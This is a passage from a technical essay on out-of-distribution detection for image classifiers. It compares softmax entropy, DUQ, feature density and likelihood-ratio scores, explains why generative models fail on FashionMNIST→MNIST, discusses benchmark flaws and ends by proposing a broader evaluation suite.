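where n is the number of coordinates in the centroid and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. These scores don't have to sum to one, so all ten can be near zero for a sneaker. DUQ treats an image as unfamiliar when even the highest score is low.

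Training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's features. DUQ also adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how much the summed scores change when the pixels change slightly. The penalty applies to values below 1 as well as above 1, so it discourages the network from ignoring changes in the image. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, it raised DUQ's score by only 0.007, about one standard deviation between runs, so most of DUQ's advantage came from the distance-based output and its loss. On CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the penalty raised DUQ's score from 0.861 to 0.927. A softmax network scored 0.906 and an ensemble of five scored 0.933.

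The gradient penalty slows training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 103 seconds with the penalty, compared with 27 without it and 21 for a softmax network. At test time, DUQ was only 25% slower than a single softmax network and about four times as fast as an ensemble of five. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. They also note that an ambiguous image can lie between two centroids and appear far from both, so DUQ can fail to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones.

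Mahalanobis distance can do badly on other data. When Ren and colleagues classified bacteria from short DNA sequences, it had an AUROC of 0.525 on new classes of bacteria, while entropy had 0.634. They suggest this is because clothing and digits are quite distinct, whereas the familiar and new bacteria are mixed on the same family tree.

### Feature density needs a regularised network

Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer and add a density over the network's features. After training, they run the training images through the network once and compute the mean and covariance of each class's features, which requires no images from another dataset. They use the density to decide whether an image is familiar and, if it is, the softmax entropy to decide whether it is ambiguous.

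Feature collapse would defeat this method. To prevent it, they use residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x), and spectral normalisation, which limits how much g can stretch the distance between two inputs. If g multiplies distances by at most L, with L below 1, then

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖x − x′‖

With L = 0.9, at least a tenth of the original distance remains after the layer, so two different inputs can't become identical.

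They tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, the dataset with many ambiguous digits, using FashionMNIST as the OOD set. For a regularised ResNet-18, the densities of digits and clothing did not overlap. For a LeNet and a VGG-16, which had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, they did. The three architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation, but results on photographs show a similar pattern:

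| Training data → OOD data | Network | Softmax entropy | Energy | Feature density | Ensemble's predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Wide-ResNet | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet→ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| ImageNet→ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.543 | 0.587 |

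Density did much better than entropy with the ResNet-50 but only slightly better with the VGG-16, where the ensemble did better than density. In the CIFAR-10 rows, the density comes from a network with spectral normalisation and the entropy from one without it, so the change of network could explain part of the gain.

Later work also links the success of feature scores to how the features are distributed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, a training term that pulls each class's features together, harms OOD detection. *CORE* (2026) describes two problems with having many features. The covariance matrix can become degenerate, which makes Mahalanobis distance unreliable, and a few training images can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so unfamiliar images look close to the training data. In its benchmarks, the performance of feature scores also differed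 between convolutional networks and transformers more than that of other types of score.

### Newer scores that use entropy differently

Some recent methods measure the entropy of something other than the final class probabilities. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, estimate how much information an image loses in one block of layers:

H(before | after) = H(before, after) − H(after)

where "before" and "after" are the feature maps entering and leaving the block. To choose the block without OOD data, they cut training images into nine squares, shuffle the squares and look for the block where the shuffled and original images differ most. With a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC over six OOD sets was 0.948, compared with 0.912 for energy. With a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the method scored 0.773 and energy 0.807. They did not test it on MNIST.

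Computing the usual entropy from earlier layers helps less. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), using intermediate layers of a vision transformer raised entropy's mean AUROC only from 0.789 to 0.800. AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.907 on photographs of plants and animals but fell from 0.798 to 0.687 on photographs of places. Energy computed from intermediate layers did worse than guessing. *MM++* (2026) uses entropy only to choose layers. Its entropy measures how evenly a layer's features vary across directions. The method selects the layers where this entropy per feature drops most sharply and applies Mahalanobis distance to them.

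Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide a BNN's disagreement among the classes. The share for class k is

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2 · mean(p_k))

where the variance and mean are taken over weight samples. The shares add up to roughly the mutual information. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, half of the samples give the first class 60% and the other half give it 40%. The sum is 0.020 nats, and so is the mutual information. If the samples instead give 100% and 0%, the sum is 0.50 and the mutual information 0.69, so the approximation is poor when disagreement is strong.

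Toure and Stephens trained on FashionMNIST and used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as the OOD set. The sum of the shares had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.724 for mutual information and 0.665 for the maximum probability. The standard deviation over five seeds was 0.009 for both the sum and mutual information, so the gain over mutual information is small. They did not include predictive entropy in this comparison. The individual shares are more useful when some mistakes are worse than others, such as when a system must refer possible cases of severe eye disease to a doctor. They also found that the way a BNN approximates its weight distribution affects the results at least as much as the choice of score.

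### When to change the score and when to change the model

Other scores from the same classifier are worth trying first because they need no retraining. The case for trying them is especially strong for MNIST and FashionMNIST, where Pearce and colleagues found that networks lost more detection performance at the softmax than through overlapping features. The choice of score should be based on several training runs and on development data that includes more than one kind of OOD input.

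1. Compute entropy, the maximum logit and at least one feature-based score from the same trained networks.
2. If another score is clearly and consistently better than entropy, change the score.
3. If none is, train a simple classifier on the features to separate ID images from development OOD images, and test it on images it has not seen.
4. If this classifier succeeds, the features contain a usable difference and another score may find it. If it fails, the features have probably lost the difference, and the model needs to change.

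The classifier in step 3 is only for diagnosis, because it may do poorly on other OOD datasets, as Lee and Kang's fitted detectors did. If one distance score fails, that does not show that information is missing, since entropy did better than Mahalanobis distance on the bacteria data.

Changing the model can help much more than changing the score, whether by regularising its features, adding training data, averaging several networks or training on outlier images. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the energy score reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 51% to 33%. Fine-tuning on a large collection of other photographs reduced it to 8.5% with outlier exposure and to 3.3% with an energy-based loss. *TIE* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for Mahalanobis distance on MNIST→FashionMNIST, but the network was trained with an extra "garbage" class, so the result can't be credited to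 the distance alone and an ordinary digit classifier may not match it.

A new score also needs testing on the kind of inputs it will be used on. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that, in large medical and industrial benchmarks, the performance of many scores varies substantially outside the settings where they were developed.

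## What one pair of datasets cannot show

A good result on FashionMNIST→MNIST looks impressive because the test has a reputation for being hard. Much of that reputation comes from generative models, which fail on the pair for a reason that has little to do with a classifier's entropy.

### How the pair became known as hard

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on FashionMNIST assign a higher probability, or likelihood, to MNIST digits than to clothing. The obvious way to detect OOD images with such a model, flagging those with low likelihood, therefore fails on this pair. Ren and colleagues confirmed this with PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.089 over ten runs, meaning that a random digit got a lower likelihood than a random clothing image only about 9% of the time.

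The black background explains most of this. The log-likelihood of an image is a sum over its pixels:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

Black background pixels are easy to predict, so each one lowers an image's likelihood only slightly, and images of digits have more of them than images of clothing. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. In an invented example, the model gives each black pixel a probability of 99%, which adds 0.0145 bits to the image's negative log-likelihood, and predicts the other pixels of a digit worse than those of a coat.

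| | Coat | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of black pixels | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of each other pixel (bits) | 6 | 7 |
| Average cost per pixel | 3.01 | 1.41 |
| Average cost under a background model | 3.51 | 1.41 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.50 | 0 |

The digit comes out as far more probable, even though the model predicts its strokes worse. The last two rows show why Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio corrects the problem. In logarithms, the ratio is

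log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, trained on randomly altered clothing images. The alterations destroy the shapes but keep most of the background. Both models therefore predict the background about equally well and it cancels, leaving only the advantage that the first model gains from knowing what clothes look like. In the real data, as in the example, the digits had ratios close to zero and most clothing had positive ones. Mean AUROC rose to 0.994. The clothing with the lowest ratios included striped dresses and sandals with high straps, which are rare patterns in the training data.

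In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) give the broader explanation that generative models assign high likelihood to any simple image. They measured an image's simplicity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.75 and −0.78. To correct for this effect, they subtracted the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per pixel value.

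With a generative model called Glow, the corrected score had an AUROC on FashionMNIST→MNIST of 0.997 when the compressor was FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493, which is about chance, with JPEG2000. On each of ten other OOD sets, including house numbers, faces and noise, the AUROC was 1.000 with all three compressors. MNIST was therefore the hardest of the eleven OOD sets for this method, and the only one where the choice of compressor changed the AUROC.

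Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) found a milder version of the problem in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a network on FashionMNIST to estimate how steeply the log-likelihood changes around an image. When they added very little noise, the estimates were about the same for digits and clothing. Combining estimates from ten noise levels separated the two better.

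None of this explains what goes wrong in a classifier. Entropy is calculated from the probability of each label given the image, not the probability of the image itself, so a black background does not automatically improve an image's score, and a likelihood ratio has no background effect to cancel. Likelihood ranked more than nine in ten pairs of images the wrong way round, while softmax entropy ranked about three quarters correctly in the same study.

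The pair's reputation for difficulty doesn't hold in the reverse test either, where Abdelzad and colleagues' ordinary convolutional classifiers averaged 0.979. A claim that a classifier does well on a notoriously hard pair therefore needs a comparison with other classifiers tested in the same direction.

### What a few pixel statistics can separate

The two datasets differ in ways that have nothing to do with the meaning of the images. The average pixel value is 0.131 in MNIST and 0.286 in FashionMNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1. If brightness alone separates them well, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a network has noticed anything about clothing. Anyone who runs the test can check this in a few lines of code:

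1. Scale the raw pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and compute the mean b of each image's 784 pixels.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of b over the ID training images.
3. Score every test image by |b − μ| / s, its distance from typical ID brightness.
4. Report the AUROC of this score, and also the AUROC of b itself, in whichever direction is higher.

The distance score is a real detector because it uses no OOD images. The AUROC of b instead measures how well brightness identifies an image's source for someone who already knows which dataset is brighter.

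The dataset averages don't determine either figure, because the result also depends on how much brightness varies from image to image. Suppose b followed a normal distribution in each dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for digits and 0.15 for clothing. These spreads are invented, and anyone running the test should replace them with measured ones. They would give:

| AUROC | MNIST→FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST→MNIST |
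|---|---|---|
| Brightness, better direction | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Distance from typical ID brightness | 0.88 | 0.67 |

In this example, a detector with no neural network does much better when digits are the in-distribution data than when clothing is. Digits vary little in brightness, so many clothing images fall far outside their range, while clothing varies so much that a dark digit falls well within its range. Kirsch's ensembles scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on MNIST→FashionMNIST, so they would not have beaten this baseline if its measured score were close to 0.88.

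Compressed file size is another useful baseline. Serrà and colleagues computed it for CIFAR-10 and several OOD datasets. Flagging the images with the smallest PNG files as OOD would have separated MNIST from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000 and FashionMNIST from CIFAR-10 with 0.997, so a detector that scores 0.99 on either pair does no better than a file-size check.

Simple statistics can beat purpose-built detectors in a realistic setting. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, built 13 tests from CT and MRI scans, covering artificial defects and changes of scanner, patient group and body part. Their baseline makes a histogram of each scan's intensities, compresses it to a few numbers and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the training scans. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans, the baseline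 accepted 25% of OOD scans on average. The best deep-learning method accepted 31%, and the best one not designed for segmentation accepted 59%.

A histogram that catches scans from the wrong machine is useful to a hospital and easy to compute. But if a histogram can catch them, it is harder for a researcher to credit a network's uncertainty estimates for detecting the same scans.

A strong baseline doesn't prove that the network relies on brightness. One can test this by pairing each digit with a clothing image of nearly the same mean brightness, discarding the remaining images, and recomputing the AUROC of entropy. If the AUROC stays high, brightness can't explain the separation. If it falls sharply, brightness may explain much of the separation, but the fall could also come from a change in the mix of clothes, because matching favours thin, dark items such as sandals. Comparing AUROC within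 each type of clothing before and after matching would help distinguish these explanations.

### The same network on other unfamiliar inputs

A good result on FashionMNIST would still be useful if it predicted results on other OOD inputs. Raina and Schmah tested their MNIST networks on three more datasets: Omniglot, KMNIST and notMNIST letters. All three consist of written or printed characters, which look more like digits to a person than shoes do.

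| Model and number of digits | FashionMNIST | Omniglot | KMNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, 500 | 0.524 | 0.145 | 0.662 | 0.542 |
| Softmax entropy, 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.662 |
| Softmax entropy, 5,000 | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| BNN predictive entropy, 500 | 0.831 | 0.991 | 0.753 | 0.857 |
| BNN predictive entropy, 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
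| BNN predictive entropy, 5,000 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.932 |

A reader who saw only the clothing column would draw the wrong conclusions about several of the others. For the ordinary network trained on 500 digits, the AUROC of 0.524 on clothing suggests that entropy is uninformative, but on Omniglot it was informative in the wrong direction. With more training data, AUROC rose steadily on clothing, while on Omniglot it jumped to 0.858 and then fell. When the BNN's training set grew from 500 to 1,000 digits, its AUROC rose by 0.17 on KMNIST but by only 0.015 on clothing.

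The order of difficulty doesn't follow human judgement either. For every BNN, handwritten Omniglot characters were easier to detect than shoes and handbags.

Preprocessing can also change what a dataset tests. Omniglot's original images show black strokes on a white background, the opposite of MNIST. Unless the experimenter inverts them, a digit classifier receives mostly white images, and brightness alone would distinguish them from MNIST digits. Serrà and colleagues describe their Omniglot images as having a black background. Any report of an Omniglot result should state which version the researchers used.

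With 500 digits, the BNN's maximum logit was the best score on clothing, at 0.917, but not on notMNIST. There it reached only 0.794, below the BNN's predictive entropy and well below the 0.904 of a nearest-neighbour score from the ordinary network.

The differences are larger when the data are not images. Ren and colleagues built a test from bacterial DNA, using the date of discovery to separate familiar from unfamiliar classes. They trained on ten classes known before 2011, tuned on 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested on 60 discovered later. Each input was a fragment of 250 DNA letters. This is closer to real use than two unrelated image collections, because a system trained in 2011 would later have received DNA from these new bacteria.

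| AUROC | FashionMNIST→MNIST | Bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 0.752 | 0.697 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.746 | 0.634 |
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.626 |

On the DNA fragments, Mahalanobis distance fell from second place to last, and likelihood, which was useless on the images, nearly matched softmax entropy. The likelihood ratio stayed in first place, but its AUROC fell by about a quarter. The share of the letters G and C in a DNA fragment plays the same role as the black background in the images. It strongly affects likelihood but is little help in identifying the bacterium the fragment came from.

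### Rankings that change with the data

The change in ranking between images and DNA could be peculiar to those two tests. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, looked for the same inconsistency among image datasets alone. They trained one architecture, a ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and combined these with seven OOD sets to form 16 pairs. On these pairs they compared three established scores, without tuning them on OOD data. They then repeated everything with a tenth of the training images.

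| Higher AUROC | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance over maximum probability | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| ODIN over maximum probability | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance generally did better than ODIN, but a researcher who tested a single pair chosen at random would have had a one in four chance of finding the opposite. With a tenth of the data, ODIN generally did better. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance needs, which is hard to estimate from few images. ODIN's advantage over the maximum probability held in both settings, so some comparisons do generalise.

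Two artificial datasets with two input features show why no score can be best on every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so the maximum probability has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray training points lie close to them. The maximum probability then has an AUROC of 1, and distance has an AUROC of 0.325. The classifiers labelled every ID test point correctly in both cases. With two classes, entropy ranks inputs in the reverse order of the maximum probability, so its AUROCs are the same.

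*OpenOOD v1.5*, a larger comparison of about 40 methods, also found no overall winner. One of the methods, ASH, removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network. On far OOD images, it had an AUROC of 0.957 for a network trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.852 for the maximum probability. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum probability did better, with 0.907 compared with 0.785 for ASH. A result on 28-pixel greyscale images is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for photographs.

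### Faults in larger benchmarks

Replacing the MNIST pair with a bigger benchmark doesn't automatically help, because bigger benchmarks have faults of their own. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists three common problems:

- Researchers study nearly the same task under different names, mainly "OOD detection" and "open-set recognition", and compare methods only within each group.
- Papers choose different OOD datasets. A survey of the test settings in more than 100 recent papers found no consistent pattern.
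- Some papers train or tune on the OOD data that they later use for testing, which makes the results too optimistic.

The first version of OpenOOD had a fault of the third kind. Some of its training outlier classes also appeared in its test sets, so a method could learn to recognise them. The new version uses separate OOD classes for training, tuning and testing. It also removes OOD test images that show in-distribution classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and runs three training seeds for every benchmark except the full ImageNet. It no longer uses MNIST as training data, only as a far-OOD test set for CIFAR.

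The new version also drops two popular OOD sets, resized copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because the resizing left visible artefacts that make them trivial to detect. Mahmood and colleagues reported an AUROC of 100% on both in their main experiments. On SVHN, which lacks those artefacts, the same approach scored between 95.5% and 99.1% for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The resizing may therefore explain part of the perfect score.

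ImageNet-O has a different bias. It consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 gave them a high maximum probability, which puts softmax-based scores at a disadvantage. This selection partly explains why Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy performed near chance on ImageNet-O.

Contamination is a further problem. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, describe two kinds in the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. Sometimes an OOD class overlaps with a training class, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Sometimes a familiar object appears by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. If a share c of the OOD images really shows familiar classes, and these images score like ordinary ID images, then

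measured AUROC = (1 − c) · true AUROC + c / 2

With 10% contamination, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have 0.905, and a perfect detector can't exceed 0.95. Contamination also lowers a network's score when it correctly recognises the airplane.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are cleaner replacements, but each has a drawback. NINCO is small, with only 5,879 images from 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes, but they come from a larger collection that many modern networks train on before they learn the ImageNet classes. Such a network may already have learned to recognize the supposedly unfamiliar objects, which can inflate its results.

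Krumpl and colleagues avoided both problems by collecting their own images. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, has 3.1 million images of 444 classes of objects, mostly foods, photographed in free fall by an industrial sorting machine. They handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine after every run, so the labels are unusually reliable. A classifier learns, for example, seven classes of almond or twelve kinds of wheat. The near OOD images show other foods, the far ones show non-food objects such as glass and stones, and the "extreme" ones are photographs from public collections. A fourth group imitates camera faults and corrupted data.

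They tested 22 methods on two architectures, with four tasks and three seeds. The table gives the average share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. It covers the maximum probability and the best method, GRAM, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's intermediate layers.

| OOD images accepted | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
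| Maximum probability | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |

GRAM's results follow the human order of difficulty, but those of the maximum probability barely do. A classifier trained only on foods accepted more than half of the unrelated photographs. The AUROC of the maximum probability was lower on these photographs (0.81) than on glass, stones and other non-food objects (0.86). GRAM also made serious errors, accepting 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts in the almond task.

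Krumpl and colleagues also argue that 5% is too many good products for a factory to reject, so they recommend a threshold that accepts 99% of them. That threshold raises the average share of OOD images accepted from 14% to 23% with GRAM, and from 62% to 81% with the maximum probability.

Results on ICONIC-444 don't necessarily hold for other images either. Nearly all its images show a single object against a uniform blue background. Feature-based methods did best on it, while methods that alter a network's activations do best on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues present it as an addition to existing benchmarks, which seems the right way to use it.

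### Why the MNIST pair is still worth running

MNIST and FashionMNIST are small, public and identical in format, so anyone can repeat a result and train many networks with different seeds. They share no classes, which avoids the contamination found in larger benchmarks. Years of published results make it easier to notice when a number looks wrong.

The test is most useful for exposing gross failures. The AUROC of 0.089 revealed a basic problem with generative models and led to the explanations based on background and complexity. An ordinary network that scores 0.524 on clothing also needs investigating, as does a pipeline whose result changes when someone shuffles the batches.

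A failure on the pair is more informative than a success. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the detectors that would work well in an application pass the test, and so do 60% of those that would not. If half of all detectors are good, a pass raises the chance that a detector is good from 50% to 61%, while a fail lowers it to 11%. The same asymmetry appears in any test that most bad detectors can pass.

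### A better suite

Researchers can test most of the questions this pair of datasets does not answer using equally small images. The following suite of tests is for a digit classifier, and most of them have an obvious counterpart for a clothing classifier.

| Part | What to run | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Train on each dataset and test on the other | Whether the result depends on which dataset is familiar |
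| Near OOD sets | KMNIST, handwritten letters, notMNIST | Whether entropy still rises when strokes and background look familiar |
| Far OOD sets | Clothing, greyscale photographs, textures, noise | Gross overconfidence |
| Ambiguous ID images | The ambiguous half of Dirty-MNIST, scored separately | Whether the score confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity |
| Altered ID images | Slightly rotated, blurred or typed digits | Whether the detector rejects images that the classifier could still label |
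| Held-out classes | Train on eight digits and treat the other two as OOD | Whether detection works when only the class is new |
| Trivial baselines | Mean brightness and compressed size, on every set | Which results require no network at all |
| Several seeds | At least five training runs per setting | Whether a difference between models exceeds chance |

The most valuable addition is a test on digits held out of training, because these unfamiliar images come from the same writers and preprocessing as the familiar ones. This removes most shortcuts for telling the two groups apart, but not all, since a 1 uses less ink than an 8. Five splits, each holding out a separate pair of digits, cover all ten.

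When clothing classes are held out, the difficulty of the test depends on which ones. A network trained on pullovers and coats may easily mistake a held-out shirt for one of them, while holding out all three kinds of footwear makes the test much easier. A network with eight classes has a maximum entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, so its entropy gap is not directly comparable with that of a ten-class network.

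The altered digits test for the opposite error, rejecting inputs that the classifier should accept. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, counting altered photographs of familiar classes as ID lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than ten points on ImageNet. Those detectors had been reacting partly to changes in style and image quality. In a digit reader, a detector that rejects every slightly blurred 7 would be a nuisance, even if it also rejected every image of a shoe. The alterations should be mild enough that people can still read the digits, and the results should include the classifier's accuracy on the altered digits alongside the AUROC.

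The suite still takes little compute because it needs only 65 small networks. Two directions with five seeds require 10 networks, and five held-out splits on each dataset with five seeds require 50. The ambiguous digits require five more, trained on Dirty-MNIST. The other parts reuse these networks or need none.

Results should list each OOD set separately, because an average can hide a failure. Raina and Schmah's BNN trained on 500 digits had a mean AUROC of 0.858 over the four OOD sets, but its AUROC on KMNIST was 0.753, and the threshold that flagged 95% of the KMNIST characters also flagged 86% of the digits. The lowest AUROC is often more useful than the mean when the kind of OOD input isn't known in advance.

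For a real application, the suite should also include inputs collected from that application. A system that reads digits on paper forms will receive blank boxes, crossed-out numbers, letters in the wrong field and stray signatures, but rarely a picture of a handbag. A few hundred such examples from real forms would test its reliability better than another 10,000 images of clothing.
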